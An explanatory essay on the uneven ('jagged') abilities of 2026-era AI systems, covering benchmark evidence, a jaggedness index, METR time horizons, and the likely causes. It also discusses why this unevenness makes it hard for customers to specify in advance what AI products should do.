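# Uneven AI capabilities and why customers cannot specify what AI products should do

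## What does it mean to call AI capabilities uneven?

Jaggedness means that an AI system's abilities are uneven across tasks, compared with the pattern people expect from human ability. The leading systems of 2026 program as well as gold medallists at the world programming finals for university teams. They have also helped make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, yet some of them miscount the coffee mugs in a picture.

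The consequences for the people who make and buy AI products are less settled. Software projects usually begin with someone writing down what the product must do. If neither the maker nor the customer can list in advance which tasks the underlying system will get right, they may not know what to write.

### Models, harnesses and products

The AI systems discussed here run on language models, which are neural networks that take in text (and nowadays often images) and produce text. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the basic training in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. The model receives a stretch of text with its last word missing and assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of being the missing one. A separate program then adjusts the settings to make the correct word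 more likely. Further training, much of it on people's choices between rival answers, enables the model to hold a conversation or write code. Nobody writes a list of abilities into the model, so developers find out what it can do by trying it.

Developers mostly test AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare them. One well-known benchmark consists of more than eight thousand primary-school word problems. The result is usually a single percentage of right answers.

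A bare model answers one prompt, the text that a user or another program sends it, and stops. It keeps no memory between calls, and it can output a request for a web search but cannot run one. People use a model inside a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, instructions, memory and permissions. A model in a harness that lets it take many steps and use tools to finish a task is an agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the "scaffolding" of instructions and tool descriptions from the harness that runs the loop of model calls and tool use, while many product makers use "harness" for everything that isn't the model. The broad sense is more useful for buyers, because they get the model and everything around it together.

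The same model can perform quite differently in different harnesses. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in several harnesses on the same tasks. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in a harness called OpenHands, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 31. The ranking reversed in another harness, PI, where Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Some of the differences between harnesses had mundane causes. For example, OpenHands ends a run when an agent keeps repeating an identical failing action. On one task, the model Kimi K3 worked out a design but sent the same malformed edit command four times, so OpenHands ended the run before the model had written any code. The same design passed in two other harnesses.

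Such reversals are specific to particular models and sets of tasks. Across many benchmarks, the choice of model still matters more than the choice of harness. The statistical analysis in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the spread between the best and worst models was about five times as wide as the spread between the best and worst harnesses. But that average is of little help to a buyer with a particular job in mind. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, compared four models in two harnesses and found that neither harness was consistently better. It concludes that a model's score is meaningless unless one knows which harness was used.

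### Two patterns under one word

Writers use "jagged" for two different patterns, and they are worth keeping apart because a customer would have to deal with them differently.

In one sense, AI capabilities are uneven across kinds of task, with a system doing expert work in one area and failing in another that most people find easy. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions about pictures, such as how many eggs three trays can hold, and kept only those that three people, working separately, all answered correctly. Eight models then had three tries at each question, and one right answer was enough. GPT-6 Astra, the best overall, solved 83.4% of the questions that require telling fine details apart but 27.5% of the counting questions, and no other model did better on counting. The low absolute scores call for caution, since the researchers had removed questions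 that models already answered reliably. The gap between the categories is more informative, though the filtering may have affected that too.

The other pattern is inconsistency within a task, where a system succeeds on one prompt but fails on a nearly identical one, or on the same one a minute later. In Mitchell's example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The total is 190 whatever their size. Several models did much worse on school word problems when researchers at Apple added irrelevant details like this.

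Those were earlier models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests current ones on 544 easy prompts, grouped in families of four close variants. Models must, for example, count how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly, and they succeeded at least once in every family. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on the close variants. The test favours questions that models find difficult, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five slightly older models had got wrong.

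The scoring rules help distinguish a missing ability from an unreliable one. A model that misses a counting question three times out of three probably lacks the ability, or at least cannot use it in that setting. A model that gets the mugs right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday has the ability but uses it unreliably. In principle, someone can find a missing ability by testing for it and then design around it. Inconsistency is harder to work around because passing a test is weaker evidence about the next case. The customer needs to know the system's local reliability, meaning how likely it is to be right on the particular task at hand rather than on average.

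### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

Researchers noticed that AI capabilities were uneven before language models existed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's powers of perception and movement. The usual explanation of Moravec's paradox is that seeing and walking feel effortless because evolution refined them over millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels like work.

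Moravec's rule of thumb was that machines would be good at reasoning and calculation, and bad at seeing and moving. Language models fit the rule only in part. The egg trays and the neon sign are failures of seeing, as the rule predicts. But *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) also gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which handled complex language tasks well but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, even though the rule predicts that machines will be good at calculation.

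The newer vocabulary does not include the rule. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues used the term "jagged technological frontier" in a report on an experiment with management consultants. They meant that AI does some tasks easily, while others that seem about as difficult are outside its capabilities. A capability frontier in this sense is the boundary between the tasks a given system does well enough to be useful and those it does not.

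The term "jagged intelligence" followed in July 2024, in a social media post by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers. His example was a leading model that gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Mollick replied within minutes to point out the earlier phrase, and Karpathy said he might have seen it. *Phrase*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list (O'Toole, 2026), preserves the exchange. *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) quotes Karpathy's further remark that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, "and it’s not always obvious which is which." This unpredictability goes beyond Moravec's point, and it matters because a weakness everyone can foresee is an ordinary engineering constraint.

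### Uneven compared with whom?

Karpathy specified that things work or fail "by human standards", which matters because people's abilities are uneven too. Even the average abilities of a large population are uneven. For example, nearly everyone can follow speech in a noisy room, but hardly anyone can multiply six-digit numbers in their head. Morris and colleagues therefore call jaggedness an inherently anthropocentric idea. They measure a model against groups of people, either ordinary adults or experts, and would count it as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses followed the same pattern as the group's. They also propose an index that reduces the comparison to one number. They compare a model and a person who both work without tools, which they admit is a simplification, since both normally have calculators and search engines.

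By this standard a pocket calculator is extremely jagged, but it misleads nobody, because nobody concludes from its long division that it could draft a contract. That kind of inference mostly works with people. As Mitchell notes, one skill often predicts similar skills, which is why a firm can hire a lawyer partly on the strength of an exam. Because a chatbot writes fluent prose and calls itself "I", people are inclined to make the same inference about it, but its skill at one task may not predict its skill at similar ones.

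In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the common picture of a single scale running from narrow AI through human-level "artificial general intelligence" to superintelligence. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's description of "savant" systems, which outdo people at some things, fall short at others, and need never pass through a stage of being broadly humanlike.

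They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are a great many of both, and no neutral way to sort or weigh them. A system that proves theorems but miscounts mugs outranks almost every living person if we weight mathematics heavily, but may rank below a child if we give that weight to everyday seeing instead. Both scores would be real calculations, and nothing outside the choice of weights makes either one the true level of the system's intelligence. Using humans as the yardstick doesn't help much, since that only builds in the weights that suit our species, and different weights might be reasonable for another species, such as dolphins.

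Chilson and Schwitzgebel call intelligence "familiar" to the degree that its outward behaviour or inner workings resemble ours, and "strange" to the degree that they do not. On this view, strange systems will make strange mistakes. They discuss image classifiers, programs that label pictures, which researchers can fool with changes people would not notice. Critics took this as proof that the programs had learned nothing real, but later experiments suggested that the classifiers were responding consistently to features of the image that people cannot see. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody treats that as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, enthusiasts cannot conclude from a high IQ test score that a machine has wider abilities, even though the two may go together in people.

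How much this should worry a buyer depends on how closely the different abilities are correlated, which philosophy cannot settle. There may be no neutral weighting, but the two philosophers say that a single score loses more information when the abilities are more weakly correlated. If models that did well at one task nearly always did well at the others, an arbitrary average would still be a useful guide. The argument also doesn't rule out every ranking, because a new model that beats its predecessor on every task is better under any weighting. And a strange system can still be predictable, as chess programs are, since everybody knows what they are for despite their strangeness.

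### The claim about customers

A specification states, before a product is built, what it must do in each situation and how often it may fail. Writing one for a payroll program is tedious but possible, because programmers then write rules that carry it out. With a language model, developers cannot write the behaviour in directly, and the situations include anything a user might type. Even the parts of the specification that are written down can be ambiguous. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how the AI should handle unusual cases.

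Product teams can come at the problem from either end. Customer-led development starts from a need that customers have stated or shown and builds to meet it. Technology-led discovery means finding uses by trying out what a technology can do, before a customer has asked for them. Most advice to software companies favours beginning with the customer. The claim under test is that AI products are an exception, and it has three steps:

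1. The abilities of AI systems are uneven.
2. The unevenness is hard to see before one has used the system on the task in question.
3. So customers cannot say in advance what to build, and uses must be found by starting from the technology.

Unevenness alone does not imply that customers cannot specify what AI products should do. Buyers of calculators and chess programs cope well with extreme unevenness because they know what these products can and cannot do. The argument therefore depends mostly on how hard the capability frontier is to see, which may differ between a first-time user, an expert in the task and a team that has run thousands of tests.

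Uneven capabilities do not by themselves show that customers cannot specify what AI products should do, because customers can know what they want without knowing what a system can do. A shop that has never used a language model can still say that it wants refund requests settled within the hour and no money sent to the wrong person. It cannot say which requests a model will mishandle, or how often. The most disputable part of the claim is whether that ignorance prevents the shop from specifying a product, or only from promising that someone can build it.

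## How uneven are current systems, and how is that measured?

This ignorance harms the shop more when the gaps in a system's abilities are larger. If a model handles lost parcels slightly better than refunds, the gap doesn't matter. If it settles nearly every parcel query but only half of the refund requests, the shop has a serious problem that wouldn't show in an average of the two. Researchers have measured such gaps, but the results depend a good deal on which tasks they choose and which people they compare the model with.

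### An index of jaggedness

The most explicit method comes from Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They begin by choosing a capability framework, the list of areas in which to compare the model with people. One option is a list of cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning. Psychologists have already reduced these to ten or twenty headings, few enough for a model's information sheet, but a high score for "reasoning" may not translate into good performance in any actual job. Practical skills such as coding and writing mean more to a buyer. However, one European catalogue of them has about 14,000 entries, so somebody has to pick a few, and the choice is hard to defend. The third option, deployed impacts, sorts tasks by what people already use AI for. That may suit policymakers, but it only covers existing uses, so it is a poor guide for anyone looking for new ones.

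Different tests use different units, so the next step is to put the scores on one scale. For each task i, the method takes the model's score xᵢ, subtracts the average human score μᵢ, and divides by σᵢ, the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how widely people differ:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ, cut off at −C and +C

A z-score of 1 puts the model one standard deviation above the human average. The cut-off C, for which the researchers suggest 3 as an example, stops one vastly superhuman result from swamping the rest. A chart of the z-scores is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the z-scores across all N tasks, where z̄ is their average:

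J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

J is zero if the model is better than people by the same margin at everything, or worse by the same margin at everything, so a low J does not mean the model is good.

Morris and colleagues give an example using two Google models, both since superseded. AIME is a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that require inferring the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

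| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores, which is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is more even by this measure because its visual reasoning improved more than its mathematics. It is also better on average, with a mean z-score of 1.38 compared with 0.49 for the older model.

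The researchers offer these figures to illustrate the method, not as a finding about Gemini. Two tasks give only one gap, which is not enough to tell whether visual reasoning is the model's only weakness or one of fifty, and a different pair of tasks might make the newer model look more jagged. J also depends on the mix of tasks. If a tester gave Gemini 2.5 Pro nine mathematics exams, with a z-score of 1.99 on each, and one visual test, with a z-score of −1.02, its J would be 0.90, almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's, even though the model had not changed.

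Which people the models are compared with has as large an effect. In the example, the mathematics baseline is a group of experts, while the visual baseline is people in general. Most adults would get few or no AIME questions right, so compared with them, both models would probably reach the cut-off of 3. J would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Tests also have a maximum score. A perfect score on AIME corresponds to a z-score of 2.50, but a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 corresponds to only 1.57, so a model with perfect scores on both would still have a J of 0.47. Once a model is close to the maximum in mathematics, better visual reasoning will make it look smoother, even if its mathematical ability is improving rapidly in ways the exam cannot measure.

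Using a large, fixed set of tasks and the same group of people would remove some of these problems and make J comparable from one model to the next. The profile would still be more useful to a buyer than the index, because the shop needs to know where a model is weak, and J is the same whether the weakness is in refunds or in poetry.

### Easy questions, sixteen times over

A z-score is calculated from the model's average on a task, so it doesn't measure inconsistency within the task. *Humanity's First Exam* measures that directly. To choose its subjects, Kelly and colleagues started with elementary mistakes that people had posted on social media after new models were released. They identified the single skill each mistake involved and wrote new questions to test it. Each question had to be easy to explain and to answer without expertise, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd.

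According to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the exam has 136 families of four prompts, which vary in wording, objects or layout but share the same logic. To pass a family under the strict rule, a model must answer each of the four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of sixteen correct answers. The model cannot search the web or run code.

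OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try and passing 92.4% of families. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%.

Part of the fall is unavoidable, because getting sixteen answers right is harder than getting one right. If Astra had a 2.2% chance of error on every answer, independently of the others, it would pass only about 70% of families (0.978^16). It passed far more than that, so its errors must be concentrated in certain families. They fall in roughly ten of the 136, where it gets about three in ten answers wrong. Its local reliability in those families is therefore far below its average reliability of 97.8%, and a user whose work resembled one of them would see many more errors than other users.

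Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. Faisal attributes 31% of all errors to misjudged positions, directions and paths, and another 23% to miscounted objects. Those shares depend partly on how many picture questions the exam contains. Letting models reason for longer before answering helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, and this result does not depend on the number of picture questions. So a buyer can't count on fixing a visual weakness by paying for more reasoning.

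The description "easy for people" needs qualification. At least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, but Faisal reports that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the leading models. If mistakes were random, a person with that average would give sixteen right answers in a row only about a fifth of the time. People's mistakes probably cluster too, on the questions they find fiddly. The exam is good evidence that models fail where people would not expect them to, but much weaker evidence that people are more consistent.

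### Research work handed to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how often coding agents finish jobs from the company's researchers without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), from March to October the agents' completion rate rose from 23% to 46% on jobs that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on jobs that would take four to eight hours.

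The success rate varied just as much with the kind of job. Between the start of August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring for problems in training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. They succeeded at 25% of jobs that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, takes the lower figure to mean that agents struggle with core software engineering, but that generalizes too far from one demanding kind of code.

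The rise since March may reflect a change in which jobs researchers hand over, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also points out. If researchers gave agents only the two kinds of job just described, and monitoring grew from a fifth of the jobs to three fifths, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% even if the agents did not improve. Sorting jobs by length does not remove the problem, because a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour coding job are in the same band.

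A shift of that kind would still be useful to OpenAI, because it would mean that the researchers had learned what the agents can't do and had stopped giving them that work. But the improvement would be in the researchers, so a company buying the same agents would not get it. The figures could instead understate how much the agents have improved, because people who come to trust agents tend to give them harder work.

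Success rates also depend on what counts as success. An earlier OpenAI report left jobs with uncertain outcomes out of its success charts, and The Rundown AI noted that more than half of the report's successful four-to-eight-hour jobs had needed human intervention. Counting assisted jobs as successes would therefore more than double the success rate for jobs of that length.

The gap between 79% and 25% does not depend on a comparison over time, so it is firmer evidence of unevenness than the rise since March. It is less clearly evidence of jaggedness, because many engineers would also call serving code the harder job. If people's success rates followed the same pattern, Morris and colleagues would count the agents as smooth on these two tasks, however wide the gap. A customer could also plan for a weakness that an engineer would expect. The mugs and neon signs are better examples of what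 makes AI products hard to specify, even though much less money depends on them.

In interviews, OpenAI's researchers also complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgment, which is harder to quantify. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

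### When the tests run out

The evaluation group METR has tried to test judgment as well as coding, and has found the strongest models increasingly difficult to measure. Its best-known figure is the time horizon, the subject of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR gives a model many tasks that people have also done, and measures each task's difficulty by how long people took. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

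The method needs tasks on which the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less. When a model passes nearly all of them, the halfway point lies beyond the longest task, and the curve has to be extended past the data. Longer tasks are slow and expensive to build, and someone has to find out how long they take a person. A METR staff member predicted in early 2026, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that the group might struggle to create software tasks hard enough to measure agents through the end of the year. Lee (2026) warned in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

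Horizon estimates become less precise even before a model can complete every task. If it fails only a handful of long tasks, one more success or failure can shift the estimate a lot. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that METR's margins of error are too wide to separate models that plainly differ. The margins for GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, overlap substantially, though users had no doubt about which was better. The wide margins don't undermine the trend over several years, but they may make comparisons between models released around the same time unreliable.

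METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

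These tasks extend what METR can measure, but the results are less certain. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but only METR's staff could judge whether an evaluation design was useful to METR, and other experts might have been more generous. For the longest tasks, the time a human would need is also an estimate. Researchers therefore know much more about AI capabilities on tasks whose answers are easy to check than on other tasks.

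A single horizon also averages over different kinds of work. By early 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Those jobs would take a person weeks or months, far longer than the agents' measured horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes them as very well-specified tasks. A compiler has to follow a published standard, so anyone can check whether it does. Few customers of AI products could describe their needs in such detail, so an agent's record on compilers may be a poor guide to how it handles vague requests.

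### The case for a single scale

These gaps could still matter little, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and new models usually beat old ones at most things. If the correlation is as strong as Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument would require, a customer could get a fair idea of a model's other abilities from a single score.

The research group Epoch AI relies on this regularity for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. The idea resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and the expected score depends on the difference between them:

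expected score = S( a × (ability − difficulty) )

*S* is an S-shaped curve that runs from zero to full marks, and *a* describes how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI fits all of these numbers together to match the published scores as closely as possible. Two models can be compared even if they were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models link the benchmarks they were run on. If coding, mathematics and general knowledge were unrelated, a single ability number per model would fit the scores badly.

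The index lets people describe AI progress as a whole, which they could not do with a list of separate strengths and weaknesses. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment in which METR used the index to compare Anthropic's models over time. Their scores had risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that show an acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot measure how much better one is than another, since a small step in score might reflect a large gain in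 ability or hardly any. If that is right, the claim that progress is "twice as fast" has weaker support than the claim that one model is "better" than another. The same objection applies to J, which treats equal steps in a test score as equal steps in ability.

Neither objection removes the common factor, the tendency of scores to rise together. But a strong common factor is compatible with large gaps on particular tasks. The correlation measures whether models that are better at mathematics, for example, also tend to be better at visual puzzles, while a jaggedness profile measures how one model's performance relative to people varies across tasks. If every model is far worse than people at some task, all their scores on it are lower by a similar amount, which does not change the correlation.

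In the Gemini example, the mathematics and visual scores both rose from one model to the next, as expected from the common factor, but the newer model was still 1.8 standard deviations further ahead of people in mathematics than in visual reasoning. Counting objects in pictures is a starker case. The best model overall on *HumanSightBench* failed most of the counting questions, although no other model did better on them. Epoch AI's formula would assign a benchmark of such questions a high difficulty, but the fit would not record that people find them easy.

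The measured correlation between tasks also depends on which models are compared. Suppose a model's score on any task is the sum of a general level and a quirk specific to that model and task, and the quirks have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between two tasks is then the variance of the general level divided by the total variance. In a sample that runs from the weak models of several years ago to today's best, general levels might have a standard deviation of 3, which gives a correlation of 9/10, or 0.9. Among today's leading models alone, that standard deviation might be only 0.5, which gives a correlation of 0.25/1.25, or 0.2.

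The numbers are invented, but the effect is general, and the quirks are equally large in both cases. A single index is a good measure of how far AI has come since 2023. But the shop is choosing among a few leading models with similar overall scores, so which of them handles its refunds best depends mostly on the quirks.

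## Why are the capabilities uneven, and will the unevenness fade?

Some of these quirks have known causes, and a buyer who knows the causes can guess where a model will be weak before testing it. The causes also affect how long a weakness is likely to last. A developer can fill a gap in the training data in weeks, but may have no way to train a model on the politics of a particular office.

### Holes in the training data

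A model learns from examples, so it tends to do well on inputs that resemble its training data and can do badly on inputs that were rare there. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) demonstrates this with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia had an algorithm solve a million randomly scrambled boards, wrote each starting board and its solution as a string of symbols, and trained a small language model from scratch to predict the next symbol. On 3,000 new boards, the model played the algorithm's exact moves 2,996 times, found a different route twice and failed twice. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

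Yet the model cannot solve a board that is one move from finished. It makes a few moves and then tries to slide a tile that cannot move. If the board is already finished, it keeps playing and loses. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so its confidence did not indicate that they were wrong.

This happens because random scrambling almost never produces an easy board. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training examples probably included none. Every solution passes through a board one move from the end, so the training data included the winning move a million times. But that board always came at the end of a long solution and never at the start, though a person would see no difference between the two.

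Adding easy boards to the training data would presumably fix this model, once someone had noticed the problem. Large language models learn from far more varied material, where the gaps are harder to find. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, suggests that rare inputs are only part of the problem. Tsiokos trained small networks to make a forecast that depended on an underlying sum. Their forecasts were nearly perfect on ordinary sequences, but on specially constructed ones their probabilities were off by up to about 25 percentage points. The networks had learned the underlying sums only patchily, which explained some of the failures but not others. Tsiokos leaves open whether large models behave the same way.

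### Answers a computer can check

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, something scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When a computer can do the scoring, developers can repeat this cycle an enormous number of times at low cost. Code suits this method because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests. Mathematics written in Lean also suits it, because Lean is a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

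The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in Newsroom America's example of choosing a new research direction. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, the policy researcher Helen Toner gives the everyday example of parents planning a child's summer, who have to juggle day camps, sleepaway camps, reviews and the plans of the child's friends. This planning isn't intellectually demanding, but it would be difficult to write a program that scores the resulting schedule.

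Epoch AI's work on whether progress has accelerated gives this account some support. Epoch AI compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer and which developers began releasing in 2024. On three measures (Epoch AI's own capabilities index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score), reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast. However, developers increased both reinforcement learning and the computation models do per answer at about the same time, so the data cannot show how much of the speed-up came from each.

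The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. Models have five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and a computer scores the results. If automatic checking were enough for rapid progress, scores on this benchmark should have started rising faster too. Epoch AI suggests that AI companies have not aimed their recent training at such restrictive conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

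Epoch AI's suggestion agrees with a theory in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026), which treats training as a limited budget of adjustments to a model. If most of the budget keeps going to a few abilities, some abilities must improve more than others by at least a certain amount. More training with the same narrow aim will not necessarily close the gap, but training directed at a neglected ability can revive that ability.

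### Misread pictures and missing context

Many failures that look like bad reasoning start with a misread picture. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested leading models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Misreading the screenshot caused 57.1% of the failures, and the most common mistake was misjudging depth. Even on tasks that require mentally rotating, folding or cutting an object, 35 of the 63 failures began with a misread scene. Models also misread the results of their own actions, so letting them look again often didn't help.

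*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on a different set of visual tasks. It attributes 53% of the failures to perception, only 5% to abstract reasoning, and most of the rest to wrong inferences about things the picture implies but doesn't show. When five or more models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. A buyer with a visual task may therefore gain little by switching suppliers, even though leading models differ on other kinds of tasks.

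Saying that a model sees badly identifies the problem but does not explain it. The difficulty of checking answers is not a good explanation, because a program that generates a picture of seven mugs can also record the correct count. Written descriptions can compensate for some visual weaknesses. In *Lost in Perception* (2026), models that had failed physics and geometry problems solved a substantial fraction of them after receiving accurate written descriptions of the diagrams. The experiment did not include the leading models, and the models it tested still failed some of the problems.

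In other cases the model lacks information about the workplace. Toner describes a colleague at Georgetown University who manages her research centre's finances. The colleague has to use several awkward web portals and know which guidance documents are out of date and whom to call for an exception. A programmer can paste code into a model's prompt, but much of what this colleague knows isn't written down.

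A brilliant new employee would also struggle on the first day, but would learn. A language model does not permanently learn from the jobs it does, although a harness can save notes for it to reread. Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* discusses the podcaster's argument that most white-collar work requires this kind of learning and that nobody has worked out how to make models do it. Of these causes, missing context is the easiest for a customer to manage, because the customer has the information and can try to supply it.

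### Can the task be simulated?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, uses one concept to explain several of these causes. It is the "sim-to-real gap", the difference between the simulation in which engineers train a robot and the real world. The company Figure taught a robot to walk in simulation, collecting years' worth of practice in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without further adjustment. Hammering a nail is much harder to teach this way because a hammer shifts in the hand, while a floor stays still. A small error in the simulated friction can lead the robot to learn a grip that fails with a real hammer.

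Lee argues that Go, programming and formal proof are like walking. Python has the same rules in training as at work, and mathematicians are likely to accept a proof that passes Lean's checks. Most office jobs are more like hammering because they involve other people and the wider world, which nobody can simulate well. Lee therefore expects AI to transform law or sales much more slowly than mathematics, and doubts forecasts of mass disruption in 2027 or 2028.

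Mathematics fits the rule well, since models struggled with basic arithmetic four years ago and have now solved some of the field's hardest problems. But Lee devised the argument partly to explain that success, so other evidence is a better test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models should complete 80% of the time, according to benchmarks, with the length they managed in research work at OpenAI and Google. The benchmark-based lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. The ratios are rough, because Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from Epoch AI's index and the companies' researchers chose which jobs to give the agents, but noise is unlikely to explain a 33-fold gap. The gap suggests that real work is difficult for models even in a field where they are strong, as Lee would expect.

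OpenAI's own figures fit Lee's rule less well. Its agents were far worse at writing serving code than at monitoring training runs. A computer can run serving code, time it and compare its output with the right answer, so Lee's rule seems to imply that this skill is easy to train. Lee could reply that the code has to work with OpenAI's own machines and software, which a training environment may reproduce badly, and may well be right. But if we only discover that a task is hard to simulate when models fail at it, the rule can only explain failures after they happen.

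WeirdML V2 is harder to reconcile with the rule, because the benchmark is itself a simulation with automatic scoring. The rule probably needs a condition, because a faithful simulation makes fast progress possible but an AI company still has to train on the task. The shop from the earlier sections could work out that angry customers are difficult to simulate, but would find it much harder to learn what a supplier had chosen to train on.

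### One weak step in a long job

Most jobs consist of several steps, so a single weakness can spoil work that a model mostly does well. Suppose a task has five steps that must all succeed, and the model has a 99% chance of success on each of four steps and a 50% chance on the fifth. If the steps are independent, the model completes the whole task 0.99⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 48% of the time.

| Change to the model | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
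|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| The four good steps become perfect | 50% |
| The weak step rises to 75% | 72% |
| The weak step rises to 90% | 86% |
| The weak step rises to 99% | 95% |

Perfecting the four good steps barely raises the success rate, while bringing the weak one up to their level nearly doubles it. Mollick's *The Shape of AI*, from December 2025, calls such weak points bottlenecks. Mollick also uses the term "reverse salient", from Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied the growth of electrical systems, for the one problem that holds back a whole system. AI companies concentrate on these problems, and when they fix one, everything that depended on it can improve at once.

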